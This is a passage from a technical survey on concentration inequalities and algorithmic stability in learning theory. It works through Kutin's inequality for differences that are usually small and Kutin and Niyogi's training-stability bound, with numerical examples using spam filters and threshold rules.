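| 52% | 0.04 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 55% | 0.10 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 60% | 0.20 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁹² |

The same rule, trained on the same number of messages, can have an η of 0.004 or of 10⁻⁹¹, depending on the share of mail that is legitimate. Training on ten times as many messages reduces η only from 0.0040 to 0.0013 when that share is 50%, but from 0.00053 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹² when it is 51%. Because p is unknown, η cannot be calculated in advance.

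At 60% legitimate mail, the rule returns the all-legitimate filter on almost every sample, so the rule's gap behaves like that of a filter fixed in advance, with a 95% margin of 0.0122. But McDiarmid's constants must also cover the rare samples where changing one message switches the filter and the true error jumps between 0.4 and 0.6. This puts every c_i at about 0.2 and raises the margin to 24. Samuel Kutin proved an inequality in 2002 that addresses such rare jumps.

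At 50%, the gap satisfies the bounded-differences condition even though switches are most frequent there. Both filters have a true error of 1/2, so a replacement changes the gap only through the training error, by at most 1/n. The switches do affect the mean gap. A fresh message can switch the filter only to the one that labels it correctly, which lowers the loss on that message from 1 to 0. By the exchange of examples described earlier, the mean gap equals the probability of such a switch, η = 0.0040.

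For a class of two filters, the bound for a finite list of candidates gives a margin of 0.0136 for any p, without requiring stability. The rule generalizes well and fails only the worst-case condition.

Only the messages on which two filters disagree affect the choice between them. If they disagree on 1% of messages and have equal true errors, a random replacement changes which filter is chosen with probability about 0.0008. Kutin and Niyogi extended the exponential rate to any finite class with a single best predictor, and Rubinstein and Simma proved that ties in a finite class give the 1/√n rate.

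Large jumps also become rare in many infinite classes. Caponnetto and Rakhlin (2005), in *Some Properties of Empirical Risk Minimization Over Donsker Classes*, study classes that satisfy a uniform version of the central limit theorem. For two-valued predictors, these are the classes of finite VC dimension. They prove that the predictors with nearly the lowest training error become close to one another in mean square as the sample grows, so adding an example is unlikely to move ERM far. But predictors that are close in mean square can still disagree at particular points.

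### Disagreement at a few test points

Kutin and Niyogi give an example in which ERM changes its predictor with almost every replacement, though usually by very little. The inputs lie in [0, 1], and the correct label is +1 from some unknown threshold θ upwards and −1 below it. Let a be the largest training input with label −1 and b the smallest with label +1. The rule puts its threshold at

θ_S = a + ξ(b − a),

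where ξ is the average of all n inputs. This threshold always separates the two labels in the sample, so the training error is 0. The class of threshold predictors has VC dimension 1, the lowest value for a class that can label any point both ways.

Replacing any example with one at a different input changes ξ, which almost always moves the threshold. The loss then changes by 1 at any test point between the old and new thresholds. Because this happens on nearly every sample, allowing for rare bad samples does not help. Kutin and Niyogi therefore rejected a weaker condition that permits exceptions among samples and replacements but must still hold at every test point.

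Replacing one training example would rarely change the prediction at a typical fresh test point. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], θ = 1/2 and n = 10,000. The distance from a to b is then about 2/n. Unless the replacement involves a or b or puts a new input between them, it changes ξ by at most 1/n and moves the threshold by at most about 2/n², or 2 × 10⁻⁸. The probability that a fresh input falls between the old and new thresholds has the same bound. With probability about 4/n, the replacement changes a or b, and the threshold then moves by an amount of order 1/n.

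This rule also has rare large jumps. If one training input is 0 and the other 9,999 are all 1, the threshold is 0.9999 and the true error is nearly 1/2. Moving one of the inputs from 1 to 1/2 brings the threshold down to just below 1/2 and the true error to almost 0. So the gap itself breaks the bounded-differences condition, with a constant of about 1/2, but only on very unusual samples.

Nearest-neighbour rules fail uniform stability on every sample. With a single neighbour, flipping the label of a training message reverses the prediction for that text. If k neighbours vote and the score is the share of votes for spam, replacing one message can change the score by 1/k. This change shrinks with n only if k grows, and Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives a useful bound only if k is well above √n.

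k-nearest-neighbour rules are very stable at a fresh test point, since removing one example changes the prediction with probability at most k/n, as in the argument of Rogers and Wagner. This bound is loose when k is large. Removing one of the k neighbours changes a majority vote only when the vote is nearly tied, which has probability of order 1/√k, as in the calculation for two filters. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a bound of (4/n)√(k/(2π)) from Devroye and Wagner on the average change from removing one example. For k = 99 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0016, whereas k/n is 0.0099.

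Soloff and colleagues average over which example is removed instead of over the test point. For any sample and any test point, at most k of the n possible removals can change a k-nearest-neighbour prediction, so removing a randomly chosen example changes it with probability at most k/n. This guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the data.

Measuring the change in loss at a fresh random test point instead of the worst one makes the condition too weak. The memorizing filter described earlier shows why. Replacing one training example changes its predictions for at most two texts, so the loss on a fresh message is practically unaffected, yet the gap is 0.30 on every sample. Kutin and Niyogi's full version also copies labels to inputs very close to a training input, with much the same result. The large changes in loss happen at the training points, which a fresh test point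 almost never hits. A useful condition therefore has to compare losses at the training examples, including the one just added or removed, as Kutin and Niyogi's training stability does.

### Losses without an upper limit

In regression, the constants c_i may be infinite even when the predictor depends smoothly on the data. One example is a rule that ignores the inputs and predicts the average training label, with squared loss. If the labels are standard normal and n = 10,000, changing one label from 0 to 1,000 moves the prediction by 0.1 and the training error by about 100. Both changes grow without bound as the label grows, so no finite constant covers every possible label.

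The gap is nevertheless small and steady, with mean 2/n = 0.0002 and standard deviation about √(2/n) = 0.014. But McDiarmid's inequality is vacuous if even one of its constants is infinite, as Kontorovich notes in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (2013). *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2019) points out that ridge regression, the regularized least squares of the previous section, also loses its uniform stability when the labels are unbounded.

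Setting aside a few samples does not by itself solve this problem, because Kutin's inequality for rare jumps still requires a finite bound on the differences in the exceptional cases, and here those differences are unbounded. Testing at a fresh point does not help either, because the fresh label is also unbounded.

To restore a finite limit, one can try considering only samples whose labels are all moderate. In the example, all 10,000 labels lie between −6 and 6 except with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵. The average label is then in the same range, so the squared loss on labels in that range is at most 12² = 144. But with M = 144, Hoeffding's margin is 1.76, more than a hundred times the standard deviation of the gap, even for a predictor fixed in advance. The argument must also account for the excluded labels, which still contribute to the true error. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári mention such splitting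 by cases as a possible remedy, though one with artifacts of its own. They instead bound the moments of the change in loss, which can be finite even when the change itself is unbounded.

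## Kutin's inequality for differences that are usually small, 2002

Samuel Kutin's technical report *Extensions to McDiarmid's inequality when differences are bounded with high probability* (2002) uses three numbers, b, c and η, in place of McDiarmid's worst-case constants. Replacing one input never changes the function by more than b and usually changes it by at most c, which is much smaller. The probability of an exception to the smaller bound is η. Kutin defined a strong and a weak version of this condition and proved a bound for each.

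### The strong and weak conditions

A function f of n independent inputs is strongly difference-bounded by (b, c, η) if there is a set B of bad samples, with total probability η, such that

- replacing one input of a sample outside B, by any value at all, changes f by at most c;
- replacing one input of any sample changes f by at most b.

The function f is weakly difference-bounded by (b, c, η) if it meets two conditions. Replacing one input must again never change f by more than b. For each i, replacing input i of a random sample with an independently drawn value must change f by more than c with probability at most η.

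*Distribution-dependent concentration inequalities for tighter generalization bounds* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) states both definitions with separate constants b_i and c_i for each input. A single b and c are enough for a learning rule that ignores the order of its examples.

The strong condition implies the weak one with the same three numbers, because a replacement can change f by more than c only if the sample is in B. The converse fails. Kontorovich considers the average of n independent inputs that are almost always 1 or −1 but can also be n or −n, with a tiny total probability q. A random replacement changes the average by more than 2/n only if the old or new value is n or −n, so the average is weakly difference-bounded by (2, 2/n, 2q). But in every sample, changing any one input to n or −n can move the average by more than 1. Every sample is therefore in B when c = 2/n, and the strong condition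 holds only if η = 1.

The weak and strong conditions differ less when no input value is very rare. Suppose each possible value has probability at least q. If some value at position i would change f by more than c, a random replacement at that position does so with probability at least q. Under the weak condition, such samples therefore have probability at most η/q for each position, and at most nη/q across all n positions. For fair coin flips, q = 1/2, so the weak condition implies the strong one with 2nη in place of η. This argument doesn't help with email texts, because almost any particular text is extremely improbable.

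### The bound under the strong condition

Kutin's theorem for the strong condition has free parameters γ_1, …, γ_n, which may be any positive numbers. In the form that *Balanced Allocations in Batches* (2023) uses,

P(f − Ef ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2Σ(c + bγ_i)²)) + ηΣ1/γ_i.

Setting every γ_i to c/b gives a simpler version:

P(f − Ef ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(8nc²)) + nηb/c.

The exponential now contains only the typical change c. The worst-case change b appears in the additive term, where η multiplies it.

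The proof follows McDiarmid's, with V_i again denoting the mean of f given the first i inputs and D_i the increment V_i − V_{i−1}. For two values a and a′ of input i, the difference between V_i(a) and V_i(a′) is again an average over the later inputs. When a and the later inputs complete a sample outside B, the difference inside the average is at most c. Otherwise it is at most b. Hence

|V_i(a) − V_i(a′)| ≤ c + (b − c)P(B given the first i − 1 inputs and a).

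The same averaging step appears in *On the method of typical bounded differences* (2012). Averaging turns a rare large jump into a small addition to a typical increment. For example, if jumps are at most b = 1 and the bad set has conditional probability 0.0003, the jumps add at most 0.0003 to the bound on the increment.

Suppose that, given the first i − 1 inputs, B has conditional probability at most γ_i. This probability is an average over the possible values of input i, so for at least one value a, the conditional probability of B when input i equals a is also at most γ_i. Every other value a′ gives a conditional mean within c + bγ_i of V_i(a). The increment D_i therefore lies in an interval of length at most 2(c + bγ_i), and Hoeffding's lemma applies as before.

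The remaining pasts make B more likely than γ_i. The conditional probability of B averages η over all pasts, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds γ_i with probability at most η/γ_i. When such a past occurs, the proof freezes the martingale at its current value. The resulting sequence is still a martingale, and each of its increments lies in a short interval. It ends at f unless it was frozen, and the probability of freezing is at most ηΣ1/γ_i.

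In the additive term nηb/c, the factor n comes from summing the freezing probabilities over the n steps. The factor b/c comes from applying Markov's inequality with γ_i = c/b, the level at which rare jumps add at most c to the limit on a typical change.

Cornec (2010), in *Estimating Subagging by cross-validation*, restates the theorem with weaker constants. The exponent has 8n(c + bγ)² in the denominator instead of 2n(c + bγ)², and both terms are doubled. The additive term depends on n, η and γ in the same way.

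### How small η must be

Take n = 10,000, b = 1 and c = 3/n. With γ_i = c/b, the additive term is about 3.3 × 10⁷η. To keep it below 0.01, η must be below

0.01c/(nb) = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Even if only one sample in a billion is bad, the additive term is 0.033, which is about two-thirds of an allowed failure probability of 5%.

At η = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the exponential term can be as large as 0.04, which gives a 95% margin of 0.152. This is about four times the margin of 0.037 that McDiarmid's inequality would give if every change were at most 3/n. The margin doubles once because the interval for D_i is twice as long, and again because the rare jumps are allowed to double c. Reducing γ_i to a tenth of c/b lowers the margin to 0.084 but requires η to be below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With Cornec's constants and γ = c/b, the margin is 0.34 and η must be below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

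An η that shrinks only as a power of n may be too large. In learning problems b is usually a constant and c is at best λ/n for some constant λ, which makes the additive term n²ηb/λ. This term grows with n if η = 1/n, and if η = 1/n² it stays at b/λ and does not shrink with more data. If η = 1/n³, it falls to b/(λn), which is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the example. That is small enough for a 95% bound, but the theorem cannot give a failure probability below that value, however large t is.

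Such a floor is acceptable if the application needs only a polynomially small failure probability. *Balanced Allocations in Batches* studies how evenly balls fill n bins when they arrive in batches and each ball's destination depends on the loads at the start of the batch. The function measures imbalance, and its inputs are the destinations of the at most n³ balls in one batch. Moving one ball changes the function by at most n^(5/4) and usually by far less, with η = 2n⁻¹⁰. Setting each γ_i to one over the batch size makes the additive term at most 2n⁻¹⁰ × n⁶ = 2n⁻⁴, which is small enough for the proof. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) applies the same theorem to algorithms for random logic formulas, where the relevant entropy changes by at most ln 2, and by much less on typical inputs.

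The factor n can also be avoided when all the γ_i equal a common value γ. The conditional probability of B given the inputs revealed so far is a nonnegative martingale with mean η. By Doob's maximal inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds γ is at most η/γ. This bound covers all n steps at once and reduces the additive term to ηb/c. In the example, η then only has to be below 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The rule from the previous section that chooses between two constant filters illustrates this. A sample is bad if replacing one of its examples could switch the chosen filter. On any other sample, a replacement changes the gap by at most c = 1/n. A switch changes the gap by at most b = Δ + 1/n, where Δ is the difference between the filters' true errors. For n = 10,000, the additive terms are as follows.

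| Legitimate mail | η | b | nηb/c | ηb/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0021 | 0.0201 | 4,200 | 0.42 |
| 52% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0401 | 20 | 0.0020 |
| 55% | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.1001 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 60% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 0.2001 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |

At 60% legitimate mail, the additive term is negligible, and the 95% margin falls from 24 under McDiarmid's inequality to 0.049. Because η is so small, one can also choose γ_i far below c/b and bring the margin close to 0.0245, which is twice the margin for a filter fixed in advance. At 52%, Kutin's additive term is 20, so the bound is vacuous, although only about five samples in a million are bad. Without the factor n in that term, the margin at 52% is again about 0.049. At 51%, the inequality gives no 95% bound with or without that factor.

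### The bound under the weak condition

Kutin's theorem for the weak condition is more complicated. As Cornec restates it,

P(|f − Ef| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(10nc²(1 + 2t/(15nc))²)) + (2nb√η/c) exp(tb/(4nc²)) + 2n√η.

The earlier proof fails because a few replacements may change the function's value a lot, even when most replacements in the same sample change it little. Given the first i − 1 inputs, a rare value of input i can then move the conditional mean by as much as b. No short interval contains every possible value of D_i, so Hoeffding's lemma does not give a useful bound.

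Applying Markov's inequality twice accounts for the extra terms, up to constants. For each i, the probability, given the past, that replacing input i changes f by more than c has mean at most η over all pasts, so it exceeds √η on at most a fraction √η of them. Over n steps, these pasts contribute n√η.

For each of the remaining pasts, we apply Markov's inequality again, this time over the values of input i. The conditional probability of a large change exceeds c/b for at most a fraction b√η/c of these values. For all other values, the increment is at most c + b(c/b) = 2c.

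The exceptional values can still produce an increment of b, which contributes exp(λb) to the exponential moment. Making the main term small requires λ of order t/(nc²), so this contribution is of order exp(tb/(4nc²)). Multiplying it by b√η/c and summing over the n steps gives the theorem's middle term.

That exponential factor makes the requirement on η much stricter. With n = 10,000, b = 1 and c = 3/n as before, the first term falls to 0.04 at t = 0.189, where the exponential factor is about 7 × 10²². To keep the other two terms below 0.01 in total, η must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the strong condition.

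Here no fixed power of 1/n is small enough for large n. With c = λ/n, the exponential factor is exp(tbn/(4λ²)). The deviations t relevant to a learning bound are of order 1/√n, so the exponent grows as √n and the factor grows faster than any power of n.

### Why the simplified theorem limits the deviation

The middle term also grows with t, so beyond some point the bound gets worse as the deviation gets larger. The simplified theorem that Kutin and Niyogi use avoids this by restricting t. It assumes that f is weakly difference-bounded by (b, λ/n, exp(−Kn)) for constants λ and K, and concludes that

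P(|f − Ef| ≥ t) ≤ 4 exp(−nt²/(40λ²))

whenever 0 < t ≤ T and n ≥ N. The limit T depends on b, λ and K, and N depends on these and on t.

The general theorem explains both restrictions. As long as t ≤ 7.5λ, the factor (1 + 2t/(15λ))² is at most 4, so the first term is at most 2 exp(−nt²/(40λ²)). The other two terms must together stay below the same quantity. Since √η = exp(−Kn/2), the middle term equals

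(2n²b/λ) exp(−n(K/2 − tb/(4λ²))).

For this to shrink at least as fast as exp(−nt²/(40λ²)), K/2 must exceed tb/(4λ²) + t²/(40λ²), which for small t requires t to be below roughly 2Kλ²/b. The sample must also be large enough for the exponential to outweigh the factor n². Because T does not depend on n, deviations of order 1/√n eventually fall within the permitted range as n grows.

For λ = 3 and n = 10,000, the simplified bound gives a 95% margin of 0.40. With b = 1, the general theorem justifies the bound at this deviation only if K is at least about 0.026, which requires η to be at most about 10⁻¹¹⁵. The simplified bound therefore requires a much smaller η than the general theorem and gives a margin twice as large.

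### Which costs are unavoidable

The square root and the exponential factor come from the method of proof. One can avoid both by truncating the increments. By Markov's inequality, each |D_i| is at most 2c except with probability ηb/c. Set every larger increment to 0. This alters the sum with probability at most nηb/c. It also shifts the conditional means of the increments, but the total shift is at most nηb²/c on average, so it exceeds a chosen s with probability at most nηb²/(cs). After subtracting these means, every truncated increment lies in an interval of length 4c. The result is

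P(|f − Ef| ≥ t + s) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(8nc²)) + nηb/c + nηb²/(cs).

In the running example with s = 0.01, this gives a 95% margin of 0.178 and requires η to be below 3 × 10⁻¹². The margin is slightly smaller than the 0.189 from Kutin's weak theorem, and η can be more than 50 orders of magnitude larger than that theorem allows.

Some dependence on η is unavoidable. Let f equal b when the first input takes a particular value of small probability q, and 0 otherwise. Randomly replacing that input changes f with probability 2q(1 − q), so the weak condition holds with η just below 2q and c arbitrarily small. But f exceeds its mean by at least b/2 with probability q, or about η/2, so no valid bound on the probability of such a deviation can be much below η/2. An exponentially small failure probability at a fixed deviation therefore requires an exponentially small η. Kontorovich, citing Rakhlin and colleagues,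 notes the same requirement for Kutin and Niyogi's method.

Kontorovich also calls Kutin's weak theorem unwieldy, and Li and Liu consider the conditions too restrictive in practice in *Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables* (2024). Lutz Warnke's later inequality, restated in *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025), has the same additive term as Kutin's strong bound. In *An extension of Mcdiarmid's inequality* (2015), Richard Combes no longer required b to be finite, because he measured deviations from the mean over the good samples.

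## Training stability and the bound of Kutin and Niyogi, 2002

Kutin's inequality applies to any function of independent inputs.

Using it on the generalization gap requires a condition on the learning rule which ensures that most replacements of a single training example barely change the true error or the training error. The condition must also keep the mean gap small, because the inequality only bounds deviations from the mean. Kutin and Niyogi compared a dozen conditions and settled on a pair that they called training stability.

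### Definitions and implications

Let S be a random sample, let z′ be a fresh example, and let S′ be S with z_i replaced by z′. Each condition in the table has two parameters, β and η. For every position i, the quantity on the right must differ by at most β between h_S and h_{S′}, except with probability η over S and z′.

| Condition | Quantity compared |
|---|---|
| Weak hypothesis stability | the loss at every test point |
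| Weak error stability | the true error |
| CV stability | the loss at z′ |
| Overlap stability | the average loss on the n − 1 examples common to S and S′ |

CV stands for cross-validation, because z′ is a test example for h_S and a training example for h_{S′}. An algorithm has training stability if it has both CV stability and overlap stability with the same β and η.

Weak hypothesis stability implies the other conditions with the same parameters, because a bound on the change at every point also bounds the change at z′ and in any average. CV stability implies weak error stability with somewhat worse parameters, which are given in the proof of the main theorem below.

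Nine of the twelve conditions combine a measure of change with a rule about exceptions. The measure can be the largest change in loss at any point, the average absolute change in loss at a fresh point, or the change in true error. Cornec treats these as three distances between predictors, each no larger than the one before, so a condition on the largest change implies the matching conditions on the other two. Uniform conditions allow no exceptions, while strong and weak conditions allow the same kinds of exceptions as Kutin's two theorems. The other three are CV, overlap and training stability.

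Weak hypothesis stability still excludes the threshold rule described earlier, because almost every replacement changes the rule's loss by 1 at some test point. For β < 1, the condition therefore holds only with η close to 1. The other conditions in the table allow such a change unless the affected points have noticeable probability or include a training example.

### A rule with a steady true error and a large gap

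Many more rules satisfy weak error stability. Kearns and Ron had already proved a version of it for ERM over any class of finite VC dimension. But Kutin and Niyogi used the full version of the memorizing filter to show that weak error stability does not limit how differently a predictor behaves on training examples and fresh ones.

The inputs lie in [0, 1]. To label x, the rule finds the nearest training input. If that input is within d(n) of x, the rule copies its label, and otherwise it answers 1. The distance d(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed and the correct label is −1 for 30% of them. Let n = 10,000 and d(n) = 1/n² = 10⁻⁸.

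Replacing one example can change predictions only within d(n) of the old input or the new one. These two intervals have total length at most 4d(n), so the true error changes by at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ on every sample. Weak error stability therefore holds with η = 0. But the rule outputs −1 on at most 2nd(n) = 0.0002 of all inputs, so its true error is at least 0.2998, while its training error is 0. This gap approaches 0.30 as n grows.

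The rule also has perfect overlap stability, because its loss on every training example is 0. It fails only CV stability. A new example labeled −1 nearly always has a loss of 1 under h_S and a loss of 0 once it is in the sample, so for any β < 1 the exceptional probability η is about 0.30.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a rule has training stability with β = λ/n and η = exp(−Kn), where λ and K are positive constants. Kutin and Niyogi proved that, for large enough n,

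P(|gen(S)| > τ) ≤ 4 exp(−τ²n/(1440(λ + M)²))

whenever τ lies between two limits, T_min and T_max. The lower limit is of order 1/n and the upper one does not depend on n. The proof bounds the mean gap, then shows that the training error and the true error are both weakly difference-bounded, as Kutin's inequality requires.

The mean gap equals the mean of ℓ(h_S, z′) − ℓ(h_{S′}, z′), by the exchange of examples described earlier. Under CV stability, the absolute value of this difference is at most β with probability at least 1 − η, and at most M otherwise. The mean gap is therefore at most β + ηM in absolute value.

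The argument for the training error is similar to the one under uniform stability. Replacing one training example changes that example's term in the training error by at most M/n. By overlap stability, it changes the average loss on the other n − 1 examples by at most β, except with probability η. The training error never changes by more than M, so it is weakly difference-bounded by (M, β + M/n, η).

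The true error is harder to handle, because CV stability concerns the loss at a single example and the true error is an average over all of them. For α > 0, we call a sample bad if replacing its i-th example with a fresh example z changes the loss at z by more than β with probability more than α over the draw of z. By CV stability, such a change has probability at most η over the draw of both the sample and z, so by Markov's inequality a sample is bad with probability at most η/α. S′ has the same distribution as S, so the probability that at least one of them is bad is at most 2η/α.

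Suppose both are good, and compare h_S with h_{S′} at a new example z. Replacing z_i with z in S gives the same sample as replacing z′ with z in S′. Let h be the predictor trained on that sample. For all but a fraction 2α of the possible values of z, the losses of h_S and h_{S′} at z are both within β of the loss of h, and so within 2β of each other. For the remaining values, they differ by at most M. On average over z, they therefore differ by at most 2β + 2αM.

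CV stability with parameters β and η implies weak error stability with parameters 2β + 2αM and 2η/α. The argument also bounds the average absolute change in loss at a fresh point, which is a stronger result. A smaller α lowers the bound on a typical change but raises the bound on the probability of exceptions. Kutin and Niyogi take α = 1/n, so the true error is weakly difference-bounded by (M, 2β + 2M/n, 2nη).

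The parameters of the two errors add, so the gap is weakly difference-bounded by

(2M, 3β + 3M/n, (2n + 1)η).

With β = λ/n, the typical change is 3(λ + M)/n. Kutin's simplified inequality then gives

P(|gen(S) − E gen(S)| ≥ ε) ≤ 4 exp(−ε²n/(360(λ + M)²)).

If ε exceeds the bound on the mean gap, then |gen(S)| can exceed 2ε only if the gap differs from its mean by more than ε. Setting τ = 2ε gives the theorem. The lower limit on τ is therefore about 2λ/n. The upper limit comes from Kutin's inequality and is roughly 18K(λ + M)²/M for small K.

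### Does the theorem need overlap stability?

For a rule that ignores the order of its examples, CV stability implies a form of overlap stability. The argument adapts a step from *On Stability and Concentration of Measure* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2004), which used it with a stronger version of CV stability.

For any example z_j that S and S′ share, replacing z_j in S with z′ gives a sample that contains both z′ and z_i but not z_j. Replacing z′ in this new sample with z_j gives S, and replacing z_i with z_j instead gives S′ in a different order. By CV stability, each of these two replacements changes the loss at z_j by at most β, except with probability η. The losses of h_S and h_{S′} at z_j therefore differ by at most 2β, except with probability 2η. A union bound over the n − 1 shared examples gives overlap stability with parameters 2β and 2nη.

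When η is exponentially small, the extra factor of 2n hardly matters. CV stability alone then gives the same theorem with 1440(λ + M)² replaced by 160(4λ + 3M)², which is less than twice as large. Overlap stability does not imply CV stability, since the memorizing rule has perfect overlap stability but not CV stability.

### The size of the constants

With λ = M = 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the margin at n = 10,000 is 1.59, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. A margin of τ = 0.1 requires τ²n/5760 to reach ln 80, which takes about 2.5 million examples.

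A rule with uniform stability β = 1/n needs only about 3,000 training examples under Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem as Kutin and Niyogi quote it, and about 1,700 under the version with the sharper constant. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) has since shown that the best possible uniform-stability bound has order β ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n), but at β = 1/n the older theorem already has the right dependence on n.

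Four differences account for the factor of about 850 between 3,000 and 2.5 million. Kutin's simplified inequality has an exponent 80 times smaller than McDiarmid's for the same typical change. Setting aside half of τ for the mean gap contributes another factor of 4. The typical change is 6/n instead of the 4/n in the quoted uniform-stability theorem, which contributes a factor of 2.25. The rest comes from the leading constant, which is 4 instead of 2.

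Much of this loss comes from simplifications in the proof. The mean gap is only about 1/n, so one can subtract it from τ instead of reserving half of τ for it. One can also use Kutin's general theorem for the weak condition, or the truncation argument from the previous section. The table shows how many examples each version needs for λ = M = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and roughly how small η must be at that sample size.

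| Version of the argument | Examples needed | Largest allowed η |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 2.5 million | 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁷ |
| Subtracting the mean gap | 631,000 | 10⁻⁷⁹³ |
| Kutin's general theorem | 134,000 | 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |
| Truncated increments | 109,000 | 6 × 10⁻²² |

The requirement of 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁷ corresponds to K of about 0.0014. With truncation, η only has to fall faster than 1/n³, rather than exponentially, if τ and δ are fixed. This is because the additive terms scale as n² times the gap's exceptional probability, which is about 2nη.

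Stronger assumptions give smaller constants. Under weak hypothesis stability, a typical replacement changes the gap by at most 2β + M/n, and Kutin and Niyogi's bound has 160(2λ + M)² in the denominator. This reduces the number of examples required from 2.5 million to 631,000. For ERM, they need only CV stability, because the training error never changes by more than M/n. The denominator is then 160(2λ + 3M)², which requires 1.75 million examples.

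### Rules with an exponentially small η

ERM over a finite class meets the theorem's assumption if one predictor is strictly better than all the others. Suppose the class has N predictors and the best one's true error is lower than any other's by at least Δ. ERM returns the best predictor unless its training error is at least Δ/2 above its true error, or some rival's training error is at least Δ/2 below its own true error. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each of these N events by exp(−nΔ²/2). Allowing for both S and S′,

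η ≤ 2N exp(−nΔ²/2).

If ERM returns the best predictor on both samples, the loss is the same at every point. ERM therefore has weak hypothesis stability with β = 0 and K close to Δ²/2 for large n. It also satisfies the stability condition with β = 1/n, so the calculation above applies. With a million predictors, the theorem as stated covers a margin of 0.1 at 2.5 million examples only if Δ is at least about 0.053. In the earlier example of two constant filters, Δ is large enough when 55% of mail is legitimate, but not when 52% is.

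Kutin and Niyogi give another example of a rule that memorizes its data. The learner tries to identify a finite set of strings, and its predictor accepts exactly the strings labelled as members in the sample. For instance, suppose all spam consists of copies of a few fixed texts, and a filter blocks the ones it has seen. Once every text has appeared at least twice, replacing one message cannot change the filter. If the rarest text has probability p, then η falls roughly as (1 − p)^n. The memorizing filter in earlier sections had a gap of 0.30 because its messages never recurred.

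They also cite a result for AdaBoost, which trains a simple learner repeatedly on reweighted data and combines the predictions by a weighted vote. If the simple learner is uniformly stable, the combined rule has weak hypothesis stability.

### Stable rules that the theorem does not cover

Many other rules have an η that falls too slowly. When ERM is run over a class of label-valued predictors, one of which is always correct, its training error is 0 on every sample, so h_{S′} is always right about z′. The loss at z′ then changes only if h_S is wrong about z′, which happens with probability equal to the mean true error. For any β < 1, CV stability therefore holds exactly when η is at least the mean true error, so η can be exponentially small only if the mean true error is too.

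The threshold rule does not meet this requirement. For uniform inputs and a correct threshold of 1/2, its mean true error is about 1/(2n), or 0.00005 for n = 10,000. Its overlap stability is perfect (β = 0) and its CV stability is good (η = 0.00005), but η falls only as 1/n, so neither the theorem nor the truncated version covers the rule. Yet the rule generalizes very well. Its gap equals its true error, which exceeds t with probability about exp(−2nt) for small t, so the gap is below 0.00015 with 95% probability.

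This example also contradicts part of a corollary in Kutin and Niyogi's paper. According to the corollary, when some predictor in a class of finite VC dimension is always correct, ERM has CV stability with η = exp(−Kn), where K is the same for every distribution. The threshold class has VC dimension 1, but the rule's η is of order 1/n for uniform inputs.

A different rule for the same class puts the threshold halfway between the largest training input labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1. Only those two inputs determine the predictor, so most replacements leave it exactly as it was. This is the one-dimensional case of the maximum-margin rule, which separates two classes by the hyperplane farthest from the nearest training points. These nearest points are called support points. Kutin and Niyogi prove that the maximum-margin rule has weak hypothesis stability with β = 0 and

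η = 2 × (mean number of support points among n + 1 examples)/(n + 1).

With two support points and n = 10,000, η is about 0.0004. The rule meets the condition that the original threshold rule failed, but η again falls only as 1/n.

In a student course project, *Sharpening high probability generalization bounds for almost everywhere stable learning algorithms*, Wu and Nichani (2021) observe that most of Kutin and Niyogi's examples have β = 0 and an η that is only polynomially small. Wu and Nichani's bound uses later techniques for uniform stability and allows β to be as large as about 1/√n, but they still had difficulty finding realistic rules with a suitable η.

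For rules with a slowly falling η, a bound on the mean square of the gap can be more useful, although it gives no exponential tail. Rakhlin and colleagues derived one from forms of CV stability and error stability that hold for all positions i at once. Their bound multiplies β and η only by constants, not by n, so the mean square is of order 1/n when β and η are both of order 1/n.

### Ties between the best predictors

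The exponential rate for a finite class depends on the lead Δ and disappears when two predictors share the lowest true error. Kutin and Niyogi proved this for the two constant filters and conjectured that it holds for every finite class with more than one best predictor. Rubinstein and Simma proved the conjecture in 2010 for label-valued predictors, assuming that any two predictors in the class disagree with positive probability.

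Their theorem states that ERM over such a class does not have CV stability with β = 0 for any η that falls faster than 1/√n. It does have CV stability with an η of order 1/√n, so this rate is exact. The same holds for any β < 1, since the loss is always 0 or 1. The theorem is stronger than the conjecture, which concerned training stability, because training stability includes CV stability. Their abstract describes the excluded rates as "super-quadratic", but the theorem also excludes slower rates such as 1/n.

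The proof is easiest to follow when there are exactly two best predictors. ERM returns one of them except with exponentially small probability, by the calculation above. If the two disagree with probability q, then with probability q²/2 they disagree on both z_i and z′ and a different one is correct on each. On the other n − 1 examples, their error counts are equal or differ by one with probability of order 1/√n, as in the earlier calculation for two constant filters. When both events occur, replacing z_i with z′ switches the chosen predictor with probability at least 1/2. Because the two predictors disagree on z′, the switch changes the loss there by 1. Multiplying the probabilities gives a lower bound on η of order q²/√n.

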